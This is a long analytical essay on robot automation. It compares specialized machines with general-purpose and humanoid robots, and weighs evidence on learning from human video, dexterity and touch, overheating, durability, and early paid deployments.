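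Better design can't entirely remove the time that testing takes. Understanding AI describes a fault that appeared in a few of Agility's robots after some time in the field. When one of them crouched, a leg failed and the robot fell over, but the leg worked again if the robot stood back up. Engineers eventually found that a circuit board had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose. Simulation might catch some faults of this kind, but only if someone thinks to model a flexing board. The formula leaves out an advantage that general-purpose robots have here. Their maker can find such a fault once and fix it in every robot, whatever its job, while a thousand different specialized machines may each have faults of their own.

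Safety approval could remain an obstacle for a similar reason. LANPDT puts fences, scanners and emergency stops at $7,000 to $35,000 per cell, so at the upper end safety equipment alone would cost more than the whole $20,000 budget. It advises buyers to assess the risks before they choose the hardware. AI could draft the assessment quickly, but whoever is responsible for the site still has to accept it, and a new design has no safety record. A factory with no people in it would need much less safety equipment and review, so specialized machines would be cheapest where automation has gone furthest.

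Drexler accepts that assembling unique parts into specialized production systems calls for humanlike adaptability. He considers automating that work one of the hardest and least important parts of automation, because it happens rarely and isn't part of the ongoing flow of production. That seems right for output or cost, but for an AI population that has to survive without people, a job that comes up once in ten years can be as indispensable as one that comes up every minute. Some jobs are also urgent. When a pump fails and a data center starts to overheat, even a $20,000 machine is no use if it arrives three weeks later.

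### A machine for most of the job and a person for the rest

Lee prefers to pair specialized machines with human helpers. He thinks a simple robot can already do 90 percent of most tasks if a person sets a box of parts beside it.

Warehouses already use specialized machines for some tasks and people for what the machines can't do. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which Rivière and Denain estimate at $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person can. It is autonomous only while it unloads, so an employee has to bring it to the right place. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks goods, works at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

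In the earlier example, the fixed machine does 54 minutes of each hour's work at $2 an hour, and the person does the other six minutes at $30 an hour. Together they cost $4.80, against $6 for the general robot. If the fixed machine costs $20,000 to design and install, it pays for itself after about 16,700 hours, or a little over eight worker-years. On jobs larger than that, the robot costs more even though its hourly cost is one-fifth of the person's, because the person does so little of the work.

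That calculation assumes the person has something else to do for the other 54 minutes. In a large warehouse, one employee can carry parts to ten machines, but at a remote pumping station the employee may be idle most of the day, and the company still pays for the whole hour. One person can supervise more machines than they can carry parts to. Edwards thinks one person could oversee 50 or more robots and step in only when something unusual happens, though he expects that people will always have to step in sometimes. His company specializes in such systems.

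A general robot could eventually replace the person in Lee's arrangement. If the $6 robot carries the parts and the fixed machine does the rest, an hour of work costs $2.40, which is cheaper than either the general robot alone or the machine with a human helper. An owner with enough volume would buy both. General robots would then spend much of their time feeding, installing and repairing special machines, and an economy might need far fewer of them than it has manual workers today. The calculation doesn't depend on the robots' shape, so they could have wheels or legs.

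Where wages are low and workers are nearby, though, the owner may have little reason to automate the last 10 percent. Cutting the cost from $4.80 to $2.40 has to save enough to cover the cost of making the robot reliable at that job, and for small or awkward jobs it may not. So companies could cut their labor costs greatly and still keep a person beside almost every machine.

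## Does a general-purpose robot need a human shape?

People who work beside specialized machines carry parts to them, clear jams and make repairs. A robot that took over all of this work would have to be general-purpose, but it could have wheels instead of legs, or one or three arms instead of two. Supporters of humanoids give three reasons to copy the human body. They argue that a human-shaped robot fits existing workplaces, that a single design gets cheap if factories make it in huge numbers, and that such a robot may learn more directly from recordings of people at work than other machines do.

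### Working in places built for people

A human-shaped robot is attractive because customers wouldn't have to change their workplaces to use it. Figure, Tesla and probably several other companies want robots that are "plug compatible" with people, as Brooks puts it. A factory could put one at an existing workstation and keep its fixtures, hand tools and floor plan, which would save much of the integration cost that makes ordinary robot arms so expensive to install.

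It is less clear how much of the human body a robot needs to copy. Brooks points out that skilled workers also use their elbows, the fronts of their bodies and their feet, and that many machines have foot pedals. A two-armed robot on wheels can't easily press a pedal, but its owner could replace the pedal with an electric switch, presumably for much less than the price of a pair of legs. Such fixes become impractical when a site needs hundreds of them, or when the robot works on other people's property, since a repair company, for example, can't put ramps in all its customers' houses.

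Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot for each task, whatever its shape. They say humanoids have an advantage in homes because they fit human spaces, but they conclude that in industry a humanoid is rarely the best form for the job. Of the five industrial tasks they examined, only picking and placing varied items had reached full commercial use. Their two examples were Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch. Vulcan can move only a little sideways or up and down, yet it handles books, bottles and bags of candy. Stretch is a single arm on a wheeled base. Roboticists Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99 percent.

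A human shape would do little to reduce the help that Stretch and Vulcan still need from people. Stretch needs someone to move it between containers, but wheeled robots already find their own way around other warehouses. Vulcan can't handle some items because of limits in its grip and judgment. It also works in a zone that people must stay out of. The general finding has exceptions. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed.

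Legs also create a hazard. Today's walking robots balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and Brooks warns that if one falls, its legs can hit whatever is nearby very hard. Small humanoids seem safe enough, but doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by about eight and, he estimates, the energy it puts into its movements by at least eight. He advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot. If a company has to keep people that far away, it loses much of the benefit of a robot that fits among them. Brooks sells wheeled robots, but his scaling argument doesn't depend on that. Agility uses safety enclosures for its humanoids, which suggests that the makers take the problem seriously too.

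### One design in huge numbers

Products usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note on how fast automated production could grow, collects estimates of this effect. In most of the industries it lists, production has to double between one and ten times before the cost halves.

Suppose two doublings of production halve the cost of a robot. If buyers split their orders equally among four designs with nothing in common, each design has a quarter of the production a single design would have had. Each is therefore two doublings behind and costs twice as much. This is a serious penalty for variety, and the best version of the argument for building one robot for everything rests on it.

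But robots of different shapes share parts. Binder notes that a humanoid, like a car, is made of metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. A wheeled robot with two arms needs the same things. If shared parts made up 80 percent of the cost of each of the four designs, only the other 20 percent would double in price, and each robot would cost 20 percent more than a single universal design. Dropping the legs where nobody needs them might well save more than that. It would also let robots run longer on a charge. Rivière and Denain report that wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours and the best four-legged ones for about two.

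The argument from volume also doesn't establish which design should be mass-produced. If one design has to serve nearly everyone, it could have wheels and two arms, unless enough customers need it to climb stairs.

### Learning from recordings of people

Many developers train robots by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task and a model learns to reproduce the movements. Recordings of people doing the work themselves would be much easier to collect. Figure argues, in a passage Brooks quotes, that humanoids have a structural advantage in learning from such recordings because their viewpoint and joints resemble ours. Tesla has workers fold shirts and pick up objects while wearing helmets and backpacks that carry five cameras.

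The strongest results so far come from *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by NVIDIA. The team gathered 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and workshops, and used software to estimate how each wearer's wrists and fingers moved. They used this data to train a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model then learned from about 50 hours of recordings of people and only four hours of a teleoperated robot doing the same kinds of tabletop tasks. Finally, the team trained it on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task.

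The robot was a wheeled humanoid with its base locked in place. Its hands had 22 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements, compared with about 27 in a human hand, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). It had to roll up a shirt, separate one card from a deck, use tongs, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid between tubes with a syringe. To isolate the effect of the video, Zheng and colleagues left out the matched recordings and varied only the hours of human footage. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, and was still rising. With both kinds of recording, the robot could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88 percent of the time. It unscrewed water bottles successfully 55 percent of the time. Most of these figures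 come from about 20 trials per task.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a more tightly controlled experiment, found smaller gains. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours, for two models. One was a vision-language-action model and the other a world-action model, which predicts how the scene will look next as well as how the robot should move. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by about a fifth for both models. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position showed no consistent decline, even though the robot had fingers. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for one model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for the other. That is 13 or 14 more successes in 240 trials, so chance could account for a good part of the gains.

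The two experiments' results differ most on fingers, where a human-shaped hand ought to help. When Zheng and colleagues removed the finger movements from the human data, their robot gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early, so it had evidently learned something from the finger data. Either of two differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results. Zheng's team had about eleven times as much video as Yuan and colleagues. They also converted human finger movements into joint angles for the robot's own hand, while Yuan's team predicted fingertip positions, an approach that had given Zheng's team less consistent results.

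Brooks's more basic objection is that video doesn't record touch. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she needed about four times as long. He concludes that a robot can't become dexterous by watching. Zheng's robot handled a syringe and bottle caps with cameras and joint readings but no touch data, which counts against the strongest form of that claim. But it had also learned from robot demonstrations, and none of its tasks involved reaching into a space it couldn't see, as repair work often does.

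### Does video only help humanoids?

Robots without human hands can learn from people too. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) worked with the robot-software company Physical Intelligence on two-armed robots with simple grippers. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks. The video for each task included something missing from the robot's own training data for that task, such as a particular kitchen or a rule for sorting eggs.

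| Task | Shown only in the human video | Score with robot data alone | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

Human video helped only when the model had already trained on a wide variety of robot data. Kareer and colleagues didn't estimate from the video how far each hand was open, so the model learned to operate its grippers from robot data alone. They also had some people wear cameras on their wrists to match the robot's cameras, which helped on two of the four tasks. So a developer can make the recordings fit the robot as well as making the robot resemble the person.

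Comparisons between types of robot hand give mixed results. In *ART* (2026), a two-fingered gripper that directly applied what a model had learned from human grasps succeeded in only 58.3 percent of trials. Adapting that knowledge to the gripper raised the figure to 86.5 percent, so software made up for much of the mismatch between hand and gripper. *H2R-Bench* (2026) tested 11 video-generation models on turning footage of a person into footage of a robot doing the same job, and nine did better when the robot had a multi-fingered hand. However, the benchmark tested how convincing the videos were and did not require a robot to handle objects. *ImMimic* (2025) compared human movements with those of teleoperated robots across four tasks and found that grippers generally stayed closer to the human movements than multi-fingered hands did, despite looking less human.

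The evidence for human-like arms is a little better. *MimicDroid* (2025) trained a humanoid entirely on videos of people playing with objects, without any teleoperated demonstrations. It matched the person's wrist positions to the robot's and then calculated the joint angles, relying on the similarity between human and humanoid arms.

Legs contributed almost nothing to these results. Zheng's main robot had a fixed base, and when the team switched to the Unitree G1, which walks, a separately trained controller handled its balance and legs. A wheeled humanoid would benefit as much from the video, and many mobile manipulators with two arms and a camera at head height probably would too.

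### Tools without handles

Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robotic arms, which changes the work instead of finding a body that can do it as it is. To drive a screw, a five-fingered robot has to learn to pick up the driver, hold it straight and squeeze the trigger. If the driver is bolted to the end of an arm, the robot doesn't have to learn any of that. Binder compares this to AI programming agents, which don't type on keyboards.

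Where a machine does need something like a hand, Binder thinks a crude one will often do. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch, and he notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He concludes that competent control can get skilled work out of simple hardware. Brooks, answering a reader who made a similar point about a woman born without a sense of touch, said that many people without arms live great lives but can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work. The two men disagree less than they seem to, because Binder expects companies to restructure the work and Brooks is criticizing humanoid makers who promise that nobody will have to.

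Some workplaces have already changed in this way. Rivière and Denain report that Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfillment center with robots. Brooks says that soft parcel packaging and suction-cup grippers developed together, each making the other more useful.

Binder envisions a robot workforce of factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases because he thinks a fast-growing automated economy would mostly produce machinery, materials, energy and more factories. The work would therefore be construction, machining and assembly. Such an economy could grow without replacing doctors or babysitters, so homes and hospitals, where a human shape is most useful, would matter little to its growth.

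This picture is in some tension with Binder's growth estimate, which uses American production methods from 2017. As he says, people designed those methods around human workers, so an economy that kept them would need many robots able to use human equipment. He expects redesigned methods to make growth even faster. That seems likely in the long run, but someone has to do the redesigning and rebuilding first.

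### One model for several bodies

A company might not have to choose a robot's shape so early if the same AI model could control several shapes. Such models separate the skills common to all robots from those that depend on a particular body. Recognizing a cup, deciding where to put it and choosing a path for the gripper are much the same for any arm, but the motor commands needed to follow that path depend on the arm's design.

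Kareer and colleagues described each movement by the position and angle of the end of each arm, the opening of the grippers and the motion of the base. Two arms with different joints can move their ends along the same path. Zheng and colleagues shared nearly the whole model between robots and added small adapters that translated each robot's joint readings and hand commands. Hands are the hard part because they differ in number of fingers, thumb design and how their joints are linked, so the same list of numbers can describe different poses on different hands.

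Using human data carelessly can make a robot perform worse. *EgoWAM* (2026) found that a model trained to copy human actions directly could learn motions its robot could not perform. Training the model to predict how the scene would change worked more consistently, since a drawer opens the same way whether a person or a robot pulls it.

Kareer and colleagues also measured how well a skill transfers between robots. They collected 400 demonstrations of clearing a table, about seven and a half hours, on a UR5 robot arm and used them to train a robot with a different make of arm, the ARX. The UR5 data improved the ARX's performance, but not as much as demonstrations recorded on an ARX did. Human video also helped on this task, but again less than the robot's own data. Zheng and colleagues found that skills also transferred to the Unitree G1, which has shorter arms and three-fingered hands with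 seven degrees of freedom. Training on human video raised the G1's success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, although the model needed some G1 data as well.

If these results hold up, much of a robot's generality lies in its software. A company that wrongly bet on humanoids would lose its production line but could keep most of what its model had learned, and might need only hours of new recordings to move each skill to another body. However, the evidence covers only robots with arms of roughly human size, and an excavator differs from a human arm much more than an ARX differs from a UR5. Skild AI trains its models in simulation on many different robot shapes, and Rivière and Denain report that its system can adapt to jammed motors and missing limbs, which suggests that skills could transfer across a wider range of bodies.

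Software can't make up for a part that the robot doesn't have. Loki Robotics built a wheeled robot that can carry a trash bag out of a building and take the elevator on the way, but it can't close the bag because it has only one arm. This is a reason to give a general-purpose robot two arms, but not a reason to give it legs.

### Who rebuilds the workplace

If a robot can only work in a redesigned factory, people have to redesign the factory first. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect many early robots to be humanoids, since most equipment suits human workers. They expect large efficiency gains later, from machines and robots that no longer have to be compatible with people.

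But they also mention that people could go on operating the old equipment while factories made new equipment for robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage in which AI directs human workers before robots can replace them, much like the society with cameras and earpieces that Cotra and Lee describe. They guess that physical output could rise about tenfold in this stage, because each worker might get roughly twice as much done, better-run organizations might triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again. These are loose estimates, and the first two assume that AI could bring most workers and firms close to the level of today's best. Binder also thinks it plausible that more people would crowd into factories during the early boom. If either is right, human workers could do much of the rebuilding, and humanoids would speed it up but not be essential.

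Humanoid robots would help most where workers are scarce, as electricians and pipefitters already are. But construction and installation are among the hardest jobs for a robot, so the first useful humanoids are more likely to tend existing machines. That could free some people for building work, if they are willing and able to learn it.

A humanoid robot could be worth buying even if it will be replaced within a few years. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. If the robot is three to ten times slower than a person, as today's usually are, it takes 18 to 60 weeks, before counting energy, repairs and supervision. A factory owner who planned to rebuild in three years could still save money by buying one, provided it could do the job. Large sales of humanoids in the next decade would therefore be weak evidence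 that the human shape will last.

How long a human shape stays useful probably depends on where the robot works. A company that builds a new factory for machines can leave out human workstations and may never need a humanoid. Existing plants will keep some of their human-sized ladders, valves and crawl spaces until the equipment around them wears out, which can take decades. In homes the human shape could be permanent, because residents will still want stairs and door handles. Elsewhere, Brooks expects humanoids to change part by part. Wheels would replace feet, then some versions would have one arm or three, and grippers or suction cups would replace many of the five-fingered hands.

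## Are today's robots held back by their control software or by their bodies?

A company can copy a better control model to every robot of the same design within a day, but to swap the robots' legs for wheels, it has to build new robots. So if software is the main limit, progress in AI could quickly make existing bodies much more useful. If the bodies are the main limit, AI progress alone won't be enough, because someone will still have to develop, test and manufacture better ones.

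Binder thinks the limit is software. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Brooks thinks today's humanoids lack a sense of touch, which training on video can't supply. They could both be right about different jobs, since reconnecting a pipe behind a machine requires a much more capable body than folding towels does.

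### Fourteen tasks and five grades

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed what robots could do without human control. They chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, favoring tasks that had economic value and required skills useful elsewhere. For each task, they looked at the best robot's success rate, speed, cost and transfer (its ability to handle objects, places or tasks outside its training), then gave the task one of five grades.

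| Grade | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary skills, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
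| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Moving a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied items; navigating underwater |

Robots are better at getting around than at handling things, because an error of ten centimeters rarely matters when crossing a room but makes it impossible to pick up a glass. Some of the tasks with low grades resemble the installation work AI depends on. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer, where space is tight and the view is poor. In the best demonstration of furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positioned the planks, but a person drove all the screws.

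Rivière and Denain consider transferring skills to new tasks and settings a bigger obstacle than robots' slow speed. They warn against assuming that the robots in most demonstrations, which were trained for one task in one setting, could handle others. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, could turn a key in a lockbox and in a door. But it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks.

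Transfer to a different lock, for example, is mostly a software problem, because the robot's hands stay the same. That gives Binder some support, though the grades are for whole robots and don't separate failures caused by a weak grip from those caused by a bad decision.

### The same robot with different training

Roboticist Benjie Holson, who worked with Brooks at a warehouse-robot company, published 15 challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. He expected it to take 12 to 18 months before robots could do the hardest ones.

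In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), which appeared about three and a half months later, the company's robots went through a self-closing door, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. They completed ten of the challenges, or eleven counting peeling an orange, which the robot could do only with a tool, against the rules. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of training data. On average, the robots succeeded 52 percent of the time and got 72 percent of the way through a task. According to Understanding AI, they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

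The company also tried starting from a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but had no large-scale robot training. With only the software changed, the robots completed none of the tasks and got 9 percent of the way through on average.

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports a similar comparison by Figure, which tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56 percent of trials after training on Figure's large dataset of human behavior, compared with 9 percent without it. Both companies tested their own systems, but the gains are too large to dismiss easily.

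The body did set some limits. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to go inside a shirtsleeve, so the robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out. Training could not have solved that, but a narrower gripper might, and the company plans to make one.

Software also limits how long a job a robot can do. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of its own work, but rebuilding a car engine takes hours. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning while robot companies work on tasks of five to ten minutes. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be cleanly separated from these shorter tasks. For example, a mechanic who finds a damaged thread while removing a bolt has to change the plan for the rest of the repair.

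Anthropic has tested an arrangement like the one Gervet describes, in which a general AI model supervises a robot-control model. Newer supervisors were better at detecting when an action was about to fail. The pair still did worse than the control model alone on tasks the control model could do by itself, but the strongest supervisors helped with tasks it couldn't. General AI progress therefore seems to carry over to robots only partly so far.

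### Learning from one demonstration

Even nine hours of data per task would be a serious handicap for a robot that has to do thousands of different jobs. Generalist and Skild AI claim that a robot can learn a task from one demonstration, which would remove most of that burden if true.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports results on ten short tasks. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59 percent of the time on average. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and a little extra training, the average rose to 83 percent. The company calls the success rates modest and says skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those learned through further training.

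Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) covers longer tasks, such as potting a plant and cooking pancakes. Skild reports that its S1 model succeeded at 66 percent of the steps in tasks it had never trained on. When the robot failed at a step, a person intervened so that the trial could continue. If each step independently had a 66 percent chance of success, a robot without help would complete a ten-step task less than 2 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because real failures aren't independent, but some of Skild's tasks have dozens of steps.

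Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked these results. Generalist offered no independent validation when it announced the model, according to Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning*. Van Weelie (2026) points out in *Skild AI launches S1* that Skild published no technical paper, trial counts or comparison with another company's model. NVIDIA has repeated Skild's figures, but it is Skild's partner and supplied the computing infrastructure.

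### Can a person steer the robot through the job?

Better training clearly lets the same robot do more, but it's harder to know how much more it could do. One way to find out is to have a person teleoperate it. If the person can do a job through the robot, its body is good enough for that job, and any failure when it works alone must come from the software.

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that software is what holds robots back. He says that teleoperated robots could clean an entire house more than ten years ago, and that even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables if a capable enough mind had controlled them. His company develops control software, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a 2024 event, apparently under remote control, which suggests that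 their bodies were capable of the task before their software was.

Binder notes that people have long used remotely controlled machines for skilled work, including handling radioactive material, building underwater structures with submersibles, and performing surgery through robots. He acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. These cases are good evidence that machines can do skilled work under competent control, but they don't show that the machines could do it cheaply or all day.

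The sock challenge shows that a robot can pass the test and still be slow. Understanding AI reports that people successfully steered the robot through the task 176 times, which produced about eight hours of data. The robot's gripper can therefore turn a sock inside out, but each sock took nearly three minutes on average, even with a person in control. Some of that delay may come from the steering equipment, but better AI wouldn't necessarily make the robot as fast as a person.

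Endurance is another hardware limit. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid copy an operator's whole-body movements. It worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when the robot crouched. The robot would therefore pass the teleoperation test in a short video but fail it over a work shift.

The test can also make a body look worse than it is. In a passage Brooks quotes, Holson explains that operators usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. An AI system could read the robot's sensors directly and move each finger separately. So an operator may fail because of the steering equipment rather than the robot's body.

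### How much touch does a robot need?

Brooks objects to training robots on video because of both the robots' bodies and the data. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. No robot hand comes close to this sense of touch.

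The data problem would remain even if someone built such a hand. Brooks argues that AI learned to handle speech, images and text so well partly because engineers had already found good ways to record and transmit them. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. He therefore expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

He cited Holson's challenges as examples of the dexterity that robots lacked. Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A camera on the wrist can see the rubber on the fingers bend, or the knife press into the bread, and the model can infer the force from that. Holson now thinks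 home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

This counts against the view that dexterity requires touch, but half of the robots' attempts still failed. Wrist cameras also help only where they have a clear view. Brooks gives the example of reaching into a bag's inner pocket, recognizing several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. Technicians who service chip-making machines sometimes work by touch too. A small camera with a light might show places a technician can't see, but it has to fit in the gap along with the gripper.

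Robots could also use senses that people don't have. One of Brooks's readers suggested training them on infrared, ultrasound, vibration and other signals. Brooks replied that he had no argument against this and was criticizing the plan to rely on ordinary cameras. Figure, one of the companies he criticized, has since moved away from relying on cameras alone. Its newer Figure 03 has cameras in its palms and touch sensors that can detect a force of three grams, according to *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. But Holson says touch sensors remain more expensive and delicate than cameras.

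Robot hands also have to last. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* claims that the best ones now match or surpass human hands in dexterity. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lived enough for real industrial use. Both statements could be true, because a dexterous hand can still wear out too soon. The Hindustan Times article also describes endurance as a major obstacle. Doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, particularly in a dusty factory, a greasy kitchen or outdoors.

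### Heat, falls and repairs

Overheating is a familiar problem with Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, the G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes. Understanding AI reports that operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of cooling.

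These breaks undermine the argument that robots can make up for being slow by working longer. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours does five hours' worth of human work. If it also has to rest as often as a G1, it does only 1.7 to 3 hours' worth, before subtracting time for charging. However, Unitree builds the G1 to be cheap, and Understanding AI says it is unclear how far other designs share the problem. Better software might help a little by choosing postures that put less strain on the motors.

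Better software can't keep a walking robot upright if it loses power. Nor could the control model have prevented the mechanical fault in some of Agility's robots, where a circuit board flexed until a leg failed. Agility encloses its robots, while 1X has made its home robot light and compliant so that a fall does less harm. Even so, 1X is excluding families with young children from a testing program planned for late 2026. Holson prefers robots with arms and a head on a wheeled base, which he calls centaurs, because they don't fall over when the power fails.

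A commenter on Brooks's essay who appears to work for Agility called the company's 24-month plan to get robots out of the enclosures "conservative". Brooks told the commenter not to expect it that soon.

Figure has tried to show that its robots' legs can last. A Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 560 kilometers in 1.2 million steps, Yeniçağ reports. The result is encouraging for the joints, but the robot drew its power from a cable, so the trial didn't test its battery. Walking on a treadmill is also very different from carrying loads through a dirty factory.

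Durability strongly affects the cost of a robot's work. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works at a quarter of human speed. If it wears out after 1,250 hours, the purchase price comes to $24 per running hour, or $96 for the work a person does in an hour. If it lasts 20,000 hours, the $96 falls to $6. Repairs and energy would add to both figures.

Repairs take human labor as well as money, so until robots can fix other robots, every new one adds to the physical work people must do. Reconnecting a loose cable inside a robot's leg is probably similar to the PC-cabling task, which Rivière and Denain put in their second-lowest grade. Old robots can also be hard to take apart. According to Yeniçağ, Figure retired its Figure 02 model on September 30, 2026, and sent most of the remaining robots to a foundry in Finland for recycling because their custom parts were hard to remove.

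### What robots do in paid work

The best-documented humanoid deployment is Figure 02's pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months in 2025, the robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, Market Business News reports. BMW adapted the plant for the robot by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage.

The total works out at about one part every 50 seconds, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on humanoids in car factories. That speed is hard to judge because carmakers rarely publish comparisons with human workers. The robot did the same operation throughout the pilot, while people nearby moved between tasks and dealt with anything unusual. The article adds that nobody has publicly documented a humanoid paying for itself on a factory line.

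Agility's Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's market summary, *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. This shows that Digit can do commercial work, but we can't tell how efficiently without the number of robots or hours. There don't seem to be any published hours or success rates from paid work for Tesla's Optimus. Unitree's robots are better known for dancing and martial arts than for paid manual work.

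Yeniçağ reports that Figure's robots sorted 249,560 packages during a company livestream of about 200 hours in May 2026, taking turns to work three- to four-hour shifts and recharge. This is much stronger evidence of endurance than Figure's earlier one-hour video, though a company can control its own demonstration more easily than a customer's warehouse.

Robots that do narrower jobs have some of the best results. Dyna Robotics' machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed quality checks, according to Rivière and Denain. In a separate 24-hour run, it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4 percent success rate and no human help. The company put the robot's speed at about 60 percent of a person's, but that would mean a person takes about a minute to fold a napkin, which seems slow.

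Two-armed robots have also begun to assemble the hardware that runs AI. NVIDIA says it is working with Skild and Foxconn to deploy them in assembling its Blackwell systems. In one demonstration, a robot installed a busbar (a metal bar that carries power) and fastened 16 screws. NVIDIA gives no success rate, but this task is closer than folding towels to the work AI depends on.

Many robots still have a person standing by to help remotely. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's software ran a laundry robot without help 92 percent of the time, and that another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At 92 percent, one person could look after at most 12 such robots, and only if no two needed help at once. Edwards hopes for one person per 50 robots, which would require at least 98 percent. Generalist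 told The Robot Report that for some tasks, robots need a success rate above 99 percent to be useful.

1X is in effect selling the body of its $20,000 NEO home robot before the software is ready. US deliveries are due to start in 2026. NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners will be able to schedule a remote expert for harder chores, Market Business News reports.

Remote help also makes it possible to run the teleoperation test every working day. If a remote worker can take over a stuck robot and finish the job, the body was good enough and the software failed, but if someone has to go to the site to replace a motor, the body failed. A customer who counted both kinds of failure for a year would learn much more about what limits the robot than they could from its autonomy rate. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer who says newer models have reduced fatigue on its remote intervention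 team, which suggests that software failures are becoming less common there. Robot companies rarely publish how often they have to send someone to replace a motor.

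## How many humanoids could be built, how soon and at what cost?

Better control software can improve only the robots that exist, and there are still very few humanoids. In an April 2026 study, Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 in 2025, whereas billions of people do physical work.

| Form factor | Made in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
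| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

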